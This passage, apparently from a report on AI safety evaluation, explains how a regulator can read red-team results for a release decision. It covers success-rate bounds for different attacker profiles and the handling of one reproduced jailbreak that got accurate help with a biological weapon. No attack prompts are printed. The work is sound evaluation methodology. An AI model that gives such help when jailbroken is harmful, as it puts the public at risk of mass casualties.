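The official still has to decide which row of the table matters, and can do this by first specifying the attacker. For a malware specialist with a week to spare and one attempt at each goal, the relevant evidence is site F, whose one-sided 95% upper bound is about 13.5%. For a casual user who copies prompts from the internet, it is site D, whose bound is about 3.3%. The official can then report that the model meets the limit for casual users but that the evidence doesn't establish this for specialists. This is more informative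 than reporting 5.0%, and it doesn't require an estimate of τ.

Such a bound holds only if real attackers of that kind are no better than the testers who represented them and face the same conditions. A specialist who can try ten times at each goal would succeed on 11% to 69% of goals, depending on how much the chance of success varies between goals. The official should therefore state the attacker's skill, time and number of attempts together with the bound.

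### One reproduced severe failure

Some findings matter whatever the average is. Suppose one of 1,500 attempts to get help with a biological weapon succeeds, and the response is accurate and complete. The pooled rate is 0.07%. If the success came from site F, F's own rate is 0.2%. Adding the results from D and E, where no attempts succeeded, cuts that rate to a third but doesn't make the prompt that worked any less dangerous.

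The site should then rerun the same prompt. If it works in 9 of 10 new attempts, the chance of success for anyone who has the prompt is nearer 90% than 0.07%. The low average reflects how hard the prompt was to find, and that difficulty offers no protection once somebody posts the prompt online. Rerunning the prompt also answers most objections to relying on an extreme result. If every attempt had a 1 in 1,500 chance of success, ten repeats would produce at least one success less than 1% of the time. A second team with its own expert reader can check that the first judge didn't mistake a plausible but useless answer for a dangerous one.

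There are reasonable arguments against giving one failure this much weight. Determined testers will probably find some failure in any model, so a rule that any failure blocks release would block every release. The developer may be able to fix the weakness within days. And an answer that anyone could find in a textbook adds little to the danger, even if testers can reproduce it reliably.

These points support a narrow rule rather than a return to the average. The official could define in advance which outcomes are severe enough to block release, such as substantial help towards mass casualties beyond what is already available, and require independent reproduction of any such failure. A reproduced failure would then block release until the developer had fixed it and the sites had tried variations on the prompt, since a patch that blocks only the exact wording would leave the risk almost unchanged.
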